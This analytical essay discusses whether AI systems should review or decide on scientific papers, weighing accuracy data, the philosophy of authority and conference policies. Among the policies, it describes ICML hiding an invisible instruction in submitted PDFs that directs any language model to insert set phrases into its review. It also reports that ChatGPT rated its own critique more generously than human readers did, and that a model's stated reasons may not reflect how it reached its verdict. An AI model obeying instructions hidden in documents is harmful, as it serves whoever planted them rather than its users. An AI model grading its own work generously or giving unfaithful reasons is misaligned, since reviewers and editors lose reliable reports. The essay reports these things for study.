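Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, then made a final decision. An override here means that the clinician kept their first diagnosis although the AI disagreed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the researchers' published counts.

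| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinicians right when the AI disagreed | Overrides right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Risk of intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
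| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were worse than the AI's own. In the other three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate, and the final decisions were better than either the AI's or the clinicians' own. The formula for independent errors works fairly well here. For the first four tasks, it predicts that clinicians would be right in 44%, 38%, 35% and 45% of disagreements, all within about six percentage points of the actual rates.

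The clinicians had some ability to choose when to override. In the first four tasks, the diagnoses they stuck to were right 2 to 9 percentage points more often than their first diagnoses in all the disagreements. But they needed to be right more than half the time, and they weren't.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that people may stop correcting a strong AI because they rely on it too much. That explanation doesn't fit these four tasks well, because clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements and would have done better to defer more often. An editor who has spent 20 years judging papers might be just as reluctant to defer.

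Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, on spinal X-rays and bowel growths, are among the three in which the combination performed best. Real systems may make recognisable kinds of mistakes that an experienced person learns to spot, but two studies are too few to establish that, especially as the clinicians were also better judges than the AI in both.

### Exceeding every expert is not exceeding a panel

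All of these comparisons are between one human and one AI, but most papers have several reviewers. An AI can be better than each reviewer and still usually be wrong when all of them disagree with it.

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time. They are then four times as likely to vote for acceptance if the paper deserves it as if it doesn't, so their vote to accept multiplies the odds that the paper deserves acceptance by four. If a second, equally accurate reviewer independently agrees, the two votes together multiply the odds by 16. A vote to accept from a system that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by only nine.

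Statisticians usually add the logarithms of the odds instead of multiplying the odds. A voter who is right with probability *p* then has a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the verdict with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct.

| Voters who agree | Odds that their verdict is right | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human at 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Two humans at 80% | 16 to 1 | 2.77 |
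| Three humans at 80% | 64 to 1 | 4.16 |
| One system at 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| One system at 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| One system at 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

When two human reviewers who are each right 80% of the time both disagree with a system that is right 90% of the time, the reviewers are right in 64% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, they are right in only 46%. A journal should follow the system over both reviewers only if the system is right more than about 94% of the time, and over three such reviewers only if it is right more than about 98.5% of the time.

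With the 90% system, the two humans would both disagree with it on 100 papers in every 1,000 and be right about 64 of them. A journal that followed the humans in those cases would make 928 correct decisions, compared with 900 if it always followed the system. Premise 4 is therefore false here, even though the system is better than either human and either one would make decisions worse by overriding it alone.

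The journal could get those 28 extra correct decisions with less work by asking a second human only about the 260 papers on which the first disagrees with the system. It would still need 1,260 human reviews, or 45 for each extra correct decision. Whether that is worth the work depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, which is greater for a drug trial than for the glue paper.

The weights also assume that a paper is as likely to deserve acceptance as rejection, and that each voter is equally accurate on good and weak papers. If only a quarter of submissions deserve acceptance, the odds start at 3 to 1 against every paper. If two human reviewers want to accept a paper that the 90% system would reject, the odds are now 27 to 16 against them, so the journal should follow the system. If they want to reject a paper that it would accept, the odds are 48 to 9 in their favour. At a selective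 journal, two reviewers who disagree with the system are therefore more likely to be right when they want to reject a paper than when they want to accept one.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

A panel can lose its advantage if its reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of papers and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, the odds that they are correct are 16 to 1. Suppose they belong to the same school of thought and are both wrong on 7.5% of papers, although each is still right 80% of the time. They are then both right on 67.5%, and the odds fall to 9 to 1. That is no better than the system's verdict, and if their errors overlapped any more, the journal should follow the system instead.

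The same applies to panels of AI reviewers. If three systems that are each 90% accurate made independent errors, their agreement would have a weight of 6.59, enough to overrule four human reviewers. If they always erred together, it would have a weight of only 2.20. The overlap Kim and colleagues found between AI reviewers' criticisms suggests that even models from different companies fall between these extremes. However, shared criticisms are only indirect evidence of shared errors in verdicts.

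Human reviewers and AI systems may also share mistakes, since models learn from what people have written. If a system undervalues negative results because most scientists do, two human reviewers won't often catch the error. Human reviewers improve a system's accuracy most when their mistakes differ from its own, even if they make more mistakes than it does.

An average can also hide papers on which the system is worse than the human. Suppose routine papers make up four fifths of submissions, and a system is right about 97.5% of them and 60% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that an editor is right about 80% of both kinds. When the two disagree, the editor would be right about only 9% of routine papers, and so should almost never override the system on those, but would be right about 73% of unusual ones. If the editor decided the unusual papers and the system the routine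 ones, overall accuracy would rise to 94%, provided someone could reliably tell the two kinds apart.

In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) ask whether a journal would still need more reviewers if an AI system verified each paper and one human expert judged the paper's significance and watched for the system's biases. One expert might be enough as long as the system and the expert answer different questions, because they would have nothing to disagree about. Once the system also judges significance, and does it better than the expert, the expert is probably wrong when they disagree. The journal would need a second opinion to know when to take the disagreement seriously.

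## Who should decide, even if the system judges better

If a journal has a system that judges papers more accurately than its editor or any panel the editor could assemble, the last two premises of the argument for ending human decisions are true. But the argument also depends on the first two, that a publication decision aims only at the correct verdict and that people have the authority to decide because they judge best.

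The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something. A practical authority, such as a legislature setting a speed limit, gives them a reason to do something. An accurate AI reviewer is clearly a theoretical authority, because if it reports that the glue paper's statistics are wrong, they probably are. An editor has practical authority, because the editor's rejection means the journal won't publish the paper, even if the editor has misjudged it. The dispute is about whether accuracy alone entitles the system to make such decisions too.

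### Raz: follow whoever helps you do better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that subjecting one person's will to another's is justified only if the authority serves the people it directs. Someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

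He adds that an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to you, and that the instructions then replace your own weighing of those reasons. He makes an exception for matters on which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who should choose his own friends even if government psychologists could choose better ones for him.

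Raz's account makes a strong case for following the system. An editor already has reasons to publish sound and useful papers, treat authors fairly and avoid wasting readers' time. If the system bases its verdicts on the same reasons and is right more often, the editor would do better to follow it, and shouldn't weigh those reasons again afterwards. For example, if the system recommends accepting a paper after allowing for its small sample, an editor who rejects it because the sample is small counts that weakness twice.

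The exception doesn't help the editor much because an editor, unlike a man choosing his friends, decides what happens to other people's work. Authors gain nothing from an editor's independence if it leads to worse decisions.

On Raz's account, however, authority extends only to people who would do better by following it, and only on matters where they would. If a system judged soundness better than editors do, but not importance, they would have reason to defer to it only on soundness.

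Even then, the editor may not have to follow every verdict. Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, argues that a habit of obeying that people can break when necessary would probably produce better results than strict deference. Raz answers a similar objection by saying that people should make exceptions only in clear cases, so that they don't have to reconsider every instruction. If the system rejects the glue paper over a figure that belongs to a different manuscript, the editor can overrule it without reconsidering every other verdict.

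In an objection to Raz's thesis, Stephen Darwall imagines a client who would make more money by always following a financial adviser. The client may be foolish to ignore the advice, but the adviser has no right to demand obedience. Raz answers that you can have a duty to follow an authority without owing that duty to the authority. An editor who ignored an excellent system might therefore fail authors and readers, but would not wrong the system.

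Thomas Christiano raises the other objection with the case of George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will do it badly. George serves his own aims best by following Nazi orders, so Raz's thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would avoid this result by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. A journal's system could easily be trustworthy. It is much less clear that a language model could recognise that responsibility, though the people who run it could.

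### Estlund: "what makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

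Most citizens never consented to their government, so Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. He disqualifies some views, such as those of people who think their race should rule others, but a mistaken view can still qualify. In Cato Unbound (2006), he adds that reasonable people could doubt whether the supposed experts know best, and that the possibility of such doubt is enough to keep expertise from justifying their power.

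Accuracy still matters to Estlund. A jury's verdict binds a jailer who privately thinks the prisoner is innocent, but it would not if the jury had tossed a coin. The verdict is binding because it comes from an acceptable procedure that tends to find the truth. It can therefore bind people even when it is wrong, and even if a more accurate procedure exists.

Editors get their authority in a similar way. A learned society or publisher appoints them, and authors submit papers under the journal's rules. Nobody checks that the editor is the best available judge of every paper, and for most papers the editor plainly isn't, which is why journals need reviewers. *The Role of Authority* argues against Raz that, in general, being able to play a role doesn't establish authority, and it focuses on the roles people actually hold. Good judgement is a reason to appoint an editor, but the editor's authority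 comes from the appointment, so Premise 2 is false as an account of why editors may decide.

This doesn't show that the authority has to stay with a human. A society could appoint a system in the same way, and authors who disliked it could submit elsewhere. Their consent would mean less if every journal used the same system. David Hume argued that people don't consent to a government just by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship, who must obey the captain or jump into the sea. A doctoral student who needs publications would be in a similar but less extreme position.

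Estlund's critics think he makes knowledge count for too little. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan says "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a cleverer reply from Jason Brennan, who argues that ignorance can disqualify people from power even if knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to it. If a less accurate editor rejected a good paper, its author could fairly ask what gave the editor the authority to decide.

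Brennan's reply is a good reason for editors to consult the system and take its verdicts seriously. But an editor who keeps the authority to decide and follows the system's advice makes the same decisions the system would. The system's superior accuracy is therefore a reason to follow its advice, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to decide. Editors who keep that power will sometimes override the system when it is right, so something other than accuracy has to justify letting them keep it.

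### What makes a verdict correct?

A system can be more accurate than an editor only if there is a right answer to compare them with. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked whether reliable evidence exists, when the decision is made, for each of ten criteria that reviewers commonly use. They thought such evidence was mostly available for only one, the completeness of a paper's reporting. They considered it limited for five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility, and unavailable for novelty, significance, clarity and whether a paper suits the journal.

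A better predictor would reduce the part of this uncertainty that is about the future. But suppose a journal has room for one more paper, and the system correctly predicts that the glue paper would prevent 50 greenhouse collapses and that a theoretical paper on adhesion would inspire 300 further studies. The editor still has to decide whether the field should give its attention to engineers' problems or to its own theory, and no further forecast can settle that because it depends on what the journal is for.

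Judging soundness also involves values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

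Suppose a paper is sound with probability *p*, and publishing an unsound paper is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. Accepting the paper has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and rejecting it has an expected harm of *p*, so by the same reasoning the editor should accept it only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the glue paper, a probability just over 50% is enough. If publishing an unsound drug trial is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the probability must be above 95%. Two editors who agree that a trial is 90% likely to be sound could still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two mistakes differently, without either having made a factual error.

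A more accurate judge can do more harm. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a system wrongly accepts 80 papers and wrongly rejects 20, while an editor wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects 180. The system makes half as many mistakes. But if a wrong rejection does one unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does five, the system's mistakes do 420 units of harm and the editor's do 280.

An AI reviewer would make fewer value judgements if it reported only the probability that a paper is sound and left the decision to the editor, but it would still make some. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who writes about this problem under the name "inductive risk", points out that researchers already weigh the consequences of error when they choose methods and interpret ambiguous data. An AI reviewer also has to decide whether to treat an unclear measurement as a failed test or as noise, and that choice affects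 the probability it reports.

The best reply is that people can choose the values and let the system apply them. A journal could specify that wrongly accepting a paper is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and the system in the example could then require stronger evidence before accepting a paper. Hullman wants this kind of openness because she thinks the usefulness of any automated check depends partly on which outcomes the decision-maker values.

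Once a journal does this, though, whoever sets the values has the most important part of the authority, and the values will always need revising and clarifying. A rule that demands near certainty from drug trials may be right in an ordinary year but wrong in an epidemic, when rejecting a sound trial could lead to thousands of deaths. An instruction to favour papers that are "useful to practitioners" doesn't specify whether greenhouse engineers count as practitioners. A system could probably predict how the journal's editors would answer such questions. But if its answers are good because they match what the editors would choose, the editors have to be able to correct any that don't match.

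Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, because people have to decide what a correct verdict is before a system can be designed to reach one. They don't have to decide on every paper, though. An editorial board could set the rules, look at disputed cases a few times a year, and revise the rules when the results seem wrong.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Turner thinks that deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read, and that an accountable person has to make that judgement.

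Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, borrows Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which others can see what the decision-maker did, require a justification and impose consequences if the decision was bad.

Anonymous human reviewers have never done well by this standard. The editor can ask them to explain a criticism, but the authors can't insist on an answer. A journal may stop inviting a careless reviewer, but that may not be much of a penalty. Wang, Spinde and colleagues add that a reviewer may mark down a rival's paper or put in too little effort, and that editors find it hard to distinguish either from honest disagreement because so many criteria lack a right answer. Replacing such reviewers with AI would reduce public accountability very little.

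An AI reviewer would in some ways be more accountable than a human one. A journal can keep the exact instructions it gave the system and run the review again, for example to audit it for prestige bias. It can also ask for a justification, though the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Imposing consequences is hardest, because a model has no career or reputation to protect. The journal can only correct it, replace it or cancel the contract with its developer.

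An editor is more accountable than the reviewers because authors know who the editor is and can appeal, and the publisher can dismiss an editor who repeatedly makes bad decisions. But signing a decision makes an editor accountable only if the editor can change it, because an editor who has to sign whatever the system produces takes the blame without having any control.

But the publisher that chose the system had control and could answer for the results. A railway company is responsible for its automatic signals even though no employee decides when each one turns red. Accountability therefore requires an identifiable person or organisation with the power to correct mistakes, but it is a weaker argument for having a human decide each case.

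### Who sets the standards for everyone?

In Times Higher Education, Gary King asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what is good science. That question would remain even if their models were extremely accurate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish between whether automated decisions are fair and what entitles the people who control the system to make them. They think researchers have paid far less attention to the second question.

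The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) shows in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* how shared software concentrates power. American courts use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to detain people before trial. If the head of the company behind it told the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, decisions could change in dozens of jurisdictions at once. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

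If one model reviewed papers for a thousand journals, its developer could influence what all of them publish. An update that made the model slightly harsher on qualitative research could affect every journal the day it was installed. No human editor has had that much influence. The developer may also have a stake in the outcome, since many machine learning papers test, criticise or compete with the products of companies whose models might review them.

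Journals' own instructions to a model could also bias its reviews. The political scientist Musgrave describes critics who see AI reviewing partly as a power play. They fear that prompts will "lock in the permanent victory" of whichever views dominated a discipline when journals adopted the technology. Musgrave attributes this view to others, but he does conclude that machine judgement shouldn't replace human judgement.

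Writing a field's dominant views into a reviewing prompt probably wouldn't make them permanent, because anyone can read a published prompt and object to it, and a journal can rewrite it in an afternoon. Human referees have always enforced the dominant views of their time, mostly without writing them down, and a field may have to wait for them to retire before its standards change. The danger is that the people who benefit from the prompt may also decide whether to change it. Authors will write papers to fit the prompt, and later editors will consult those published papers to see what good work looks like.

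Rost applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination to powerful AI. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other unchecked, even if it never does. A developer that had always behaved well would still dominate journals that couldn't inspect its model, refuse an update or switch to a competitor. Being able to do all three would greatly reduce that domination, however accurate the model was.

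They would need people capable of using those powers. Rost warns that when an AI far exceeds the people it governs, safeguards that seem separate start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. He is writing about a superintelligent authority, and a journal's system would be much narrower. But audits, appeals and the choice of a new model all require people who can still judge papers, and editors who had approved the system's verdicts for 20 years might have lost that ability.

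### A rejection that the editor cannot check

Suppose the glue team submits a second paper, claiming that a new glue gets stronger in damp air. The editor finds it convincing, but the system rejects it as unsound. The rejection rests on a long calculation of how water moves through the glue, which neither the editor nor anyone the editor can reach can follow. The system has been right on 95% of the papers whose soundness later research tested, while the editor is right about 80% of the time.

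For Raz, the editor doesn't have to understand the calculation. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that people must still be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The system's record can support such a belief if other laboratories, rather than the system, established which papers were sound. The record should also include rejected papers that were published elsewhere, because a record of only the papers the journal accepted can't show how often the system rejects good ones.

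If the record passes these tests, the editor would be right in only about 17% of such disagreements, assuming the editor and the system err independently. The editor should therefore believe that the paper is probably unsound. Finding the paper convincing isn't an additional reason to accept it, because the 17% already accounts for the editor's disagreement.

Even so, the editor shouldn't reject it immediately. The authors may be the only people who can follow the calculation, so the editor should send it to them and let them reply. Before an influential criticism affects the decision, Wang, Spinde and colleagues would have someone check whether the evidence supports it, whether it interprets the paper correctly and whether it is serious enough to justify its effect. The editor can't answer the first question but may be able to help with the other two. For instance, the calculation might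 assume a different kind of glue, or it might undermine the claim only at very high humidity, in which case the authors could narrow their conclusion.

If the authors can't find a mistake either, the editor should reject the paper, even if the editor still finds it convincing. The authors may feel that the journal owes them a reason that someone there understands. A patient can sensibly take a drug that works for unknown reasons, but the patient chooses that risk, while the editor imposes one on the authors. Lazar argues that people who govern others must be able to explain their decisions well enough for the community to tell whether they are governing legitimately. The journal could explain why it trusts the system, publish the system's record and tell the authors how to appeal. That might satisfy Lazar's requirement when the dispute is about a fact and the record is good, but it would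 be a weak justification if the journal had never checked the record.

The editor would have more freedom if the system had estimated a 70% chance that the paper was sound and rejected it only because the journal's instructions required 80%. The editor could then accept the paper without disputing that estimate. They might reasonably decide that a mistaken claim about this glue would harm nobody and that other laboratories should have the chance to test it.

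## Ways of dividing the work between people and systems

An editor can keep the final decision and still hand over most of the reviewing to AI. Conferences have tried some ways of dividing the work, and scholars have proposed others. These range from banning AI to having a journal ask human reviewers only about its hardest cases. They differ in who writes the criticisms, who turns them into a score, and how many papers human reviewers read.

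### Bans and limited use

ICML wrote two policies on language models for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A prohibited their use at every stage, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish a review they had already written. They couldn't ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors, and they could upload the paper only to services that wouldn't train on it. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers.

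Under both policies, people write the criticisms and make the decisions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that their top priority is making sure reviewers don't delegate the evaluation of papers. Some senior researchers had told them that earlier bans were unrealistic, and others that delegated reviews were worse and made authors lose trust in the conference. In a survey of past reviewers, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred Policy A for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B, but only 74 of the 500 people invited replied, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

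Policy B is hard to enforce because a review legitimately polished with AI can look like one that AI wrote. To enforce Policy A, the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every review that the method flagged. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

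The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, because 398 of these reviewers were authors nominated to review in return for submitting those papers. The real number of breaches was probably higher. The organisers admit that the trap was easy to avoid and publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it mostly caught people who uploaded a paper to an AI and pasted its output into their review.

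The organisers acted because the reviewers had broken an agreement, and did not judge the quality of the deleted reviews. They argue that the conference depends on trust. Their response is a reasonable way to protect a credential, since an acceptance means less if people suspect that nobody read the paper, but it is a poor way to filter papers. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, the conference turned away around 130 that it would otherwise have accepted, and their co-authors may have done nothing wrong.

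Recht, in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, calls the exercise a farce. He mocks a policy based on a survey that few people answered, and predicts, probably correctly, that next year's reviewers will check for watermarks before they upload anything. His deeper complaint is that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and therefore better suited to a language model. That complaint applies more to the policing than to the policies, which reserve for people the part of reviewing that is hardest to reduce to rules.

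Recht also describes a talk in which Mel Andrews accused supporters of AI reviewing of confusing two problems: the burden on reviewers and the failure of review to keep out invalid papers. Andrews claims that AI can't solve the second because any truth in a language model's text is accidental. Recht doesn't fully endorse this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a model that found 96% of the errors planted in clinical trials. But the distinction is useful, because a way of dividing the work can save reviewers' time without catching any more errors.

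Journals and conferences have set different rules on reviewers' use of AI. In May 2024, *Lancet Respiratory Medicine* barred reviewers from using AI to assess a paper and from uploading their own comments to an AI tool to improve the wording. Nine other leading critical care journals had no statement on AI in peer review, according to *Generative artificial intelligence is infiltrating peer review process*. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers who used a language model to disclose its use and take responsibility for the output.

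Strict rules on AI use don't guarantee compliance. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* (Bauchner and Rivara, 2026) cites a survey in which 53% of 909 scientists admitted using language models when reviewing, although some journals forbid it. In June, Bauchner recommended in *Reply to “AI-assisted peer review”* (2026) that journals relax their instructions and simply ask reviewers to acknowledge any use. Lamar Pierce, editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, warns in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) that static policies will soon be out of date.

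### Advice to reviewers

A conference can use AI to criticise reviewers' drafts instead of restricting how reviewers use it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this approach at ICLR in 2025. The researchers' program looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer in the test group submitted a review, the program posted suggestions, which the reviewer could adopt or ignore. For comparison, the researchers set aside papers whose reviews received no feedback.

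The program gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. A later account, *A large scale randomized study of large language model feedback*, reports that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, adopting over 12,000 suggestions. That is a little over two per revised review. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the comparison group, according to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*. Experts who didn't know which reviewers had received AI help consistently found the AI-assisted reviews clearer and more informative.

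Reviewers who chose to revise may have been more conscientious to begin with, so it is fairer to compare everyone who was offered feedback with everyone who wasn't. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Thakkar and colleagues report that the reviews became more specific and easier to act on. They note that reviewers who ignored the suggestions can dilute the measured effect. If the other 73% changed nothing, an 80-word gain among those who revised averages about 22 words per review across everyone offered feedback. According to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*, the program ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model might give better advice.

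The trial described in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* was not designed to change which papers were accepted. The organisers promised that authors and area chairs wouldn't see the suggestions given to reviewers, and that the suggestions wouldn't be a factor in acceptance decisions. The suggestions could affect a decision only by changing a reviewer's comments or score. They therefore mainly serve the purpose of giving authors feedback, with some benefit to quality control when a reviewer withdraws a criticism that misreads the paper.

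Advice about the paper itself would have wider effects. Hullman points out that even a tool that tells human reviewers which checks a paper has passed will encourage authors to write papers that pass those checks. ICLR's program largely avoided this problem because it assessed the reviews, and authors never saw its comments.

### AI review before human review

Bauchner and Rivara want AI to review a paper before the editor decides whether to send it to human reviewers. The journal would first confirm that the paper was within its scope and met basic requirements. After the AI review, the editor could send the paper to human reviewers, return it to the authors with initial comments, or reject it. Human reviewers would still assess the papers sent to them, and the AI would be an extra check, like the plagiarism software many journals already use.

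Many of the tasks Bauchner and Rivara have in mind are tedious for people and easy to specify. For a clinical trial, the system could look up whether the researchers registered their plan before collecting data and reported the outcome they had registered. It could also check references, look for manipulated images and compare the paper with the relevant reporting guideline. Bauchner and Rivara know of little evidence that human reviewers check papers against most of these guidelines, even when editors ask them to.

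The medical journal *NEJM AI* has combined AI and human review, and its editors described the successes and difficulties in an editorial in late 2025. One of the editors, Isaac Kohane, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers. AAAI-26 produced AI reviews on a much larger scale, but it added them to the usual human reviews, so nobody had less to read.

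Screening saves work only if the editor turns some papers away without consulting a human reviewer, and the number turned away can depend heavily on which model the journal uses. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that their authors had used no AI, Google's Pro model rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher, and its Argon model 80%. If a journal turned away every paper rated below "weak accept", it would turn away about 10 of 1,000 similar submissions using Pro and about 200 using Argon.

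Google's safety filter also flagged an image in the PDFs of three papers, which prevented Argon from reviewing them. At the same rate, a conference with 25,000 submissions would have about 500 papers without a review. Since the reviews cost 5.8 cents each on average, an editor could run several models and ask a person whenever the models disagreed, but this wouldn't catch mistakes the models share. Screening is safest when the system reports a specific fault that the editor can confirm, such as a missing registration.

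Screening also produces more comments for authors to answer. Mondal objected in a comment that AI-assisted review adds to authors' workload. In his reply, Bauchner mentions an AI review of more than 3,000 words, almost as long as the manuscript. He proposes that editors tell authors which comments need a reply, whether they came from AI or from people. That would meet much of Mondal's objection, but editors would have to read the long reviews themselves.

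### Separating criticism from the score

A reviewer who misreads a paper usually gives it a low score, and the area chair sees the score first. Wang, Spinde and colleagues propose that whoever writes a criticism shouldn't decide alone how much it counts. In one version of their scheme, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and people rate the paper and note where they disagree with the critique. Separately, human reviewers write critiques of the same paper, and the AI checks each critique against the manuscript and works out what rating it supports. Neither group sees the other's work until the area chair receives everything and decides.

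Instead of four people writing full reviews of a paper, two could write reviews while the other two check an AI's critique. If a full review takes four hours and a check takes one, the human reviewers' total would fall from 16 hours to 10, though the area chair may have more to read.

The researchers tried the scheme on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four newly recruited researchers read a critique by ChatGPT 5.1 and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, two of them without ever consulting the paper itself. They agreed more closely than the original reviewers, but they had all read the same critique and could have repeated its mistakes. They found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, though one thought it made their judgement worse.

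ChatGPT then read the four original reviews without the scores and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It inferred a 6 from the critique by the reviewer who had given the paper a 3, and flagged that critique as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. An area chair would want to know about this gap, but it could mean either that the reviewer was too harsh or that ChatGPT was too generous, and no inferred rating was lower than the original. When ChatGPT assessed its own critique, it flagged no faults and inferred an 8, well above the ratings people had given after reading the same text.

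The area chair in the experiment rejected the paper, as ICLR had, and found the job neither easier nor harder. A test on one paper can show that people can follow the procedure, but not that it improves decisions. The case for trying it is strongest where a single unsupported score can get a paper rejected. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that conferences start by having AI check existing human reviews, which would add less to the process than the full procedure.

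### AI review by default

King and Worthington would go much further. Under the option they consider most realistic, a journal would stop routinely using human reviewers and publish an official prompt for an AI reviewer. Authors would run the prompt on their manuscript and revise as often as they liked. They would then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements.

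The editor could also commission a second AI review with a private prompt, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner stresses that the editor would still make the decision. He considers the scheme close to a half-serious proposal by Paul Bloom, which included a public prompt. Bloom thinks AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid.

The main attraction is speed. King told Times Higher Education to imagine a review process that takes a week and a half. Turner's paper on AI in peer review has been under review for more than six months. He and his colleagues sent back a revision in under a week, but a reviewer then stopped responding, which caused part of the delay.

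King and Worthington's evidence concerns only the first half of the scheme, in which authors use AI reviews to improve their papers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks their paper claims more than it demonstrates. He ran the paper through Claude Opus 5.5 with one of their prompts and got a generally critical report recommending major revision. Their proposal would have required them to answer that report in their letter.

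The private prompt is meant to deal with authors who revise a paper against a known AI reviewer until it passes. It would help against papers tailored to the exact wording of the public prompt, but if the same model produces both reviews, prose that raises the score under one prompt might well raise it under the other. A journal could test this before relying on the scheme by having AI rewrite some papers without adding evidence and comparing how much the scores rise under each prompt. Using a different company's model for the private review would probably be safer than just changing the prompt.

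If an editor gets two AI reviews of every paper and sends only the hard cases to human reviewers, the amount of human work saved depends on how many cases are hard. A journal with 1,000 submissions and three human reviewers for each needs 3,000 reviews. If it sent out only a fifth of the papers, it would need 600. But the editor has to recognise the hard cases, and the most dangerous ones may look easy. If both AI reviews underrate an unusual method for the same reason, the editor sees two reports that agree and has no obvious reason to ask anyone else.

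A journal could guard against this by sending a random sample of the apparently easy papers to human reviewers. Sampling 5% of the other 800 papers would require 120 more reviews, for a total of 720. The editor would then have at least some evidence of what the AI reviews were missing.

### Ratings without reviewers

The last step is to let AI rate papers against written criteria, with no human reviewer. Bryan Wilder makes a case for this at machine learning conferences in *What’s next for machine learning peer review?* He expects leading models to apply a conference's stated criteria much better than its average reviewer does, though he doesn't claim they are better than the best people. He wants proper evaluations, but he thinks the current system is easy to improve on. His main worry is that every paper would be judged according to the same taste, a problem that more capable models wouldn't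 solve.

Rechavi's QED Scores already work without reviewers, although they rate preprints that anyone can read and don't decide what gets published. Rechavi told The Scientist that even a fairly shallow reading of a paper takes eight hours and that each paper needs three reviewers. At that rate, people would have needed about 1.4 million hours to assess the 57,455 preprints his system scored. Nobody was going to do that work, so the scores don't replace human judgement of those preprints, as they would if a journal used similar scores to reject papers.

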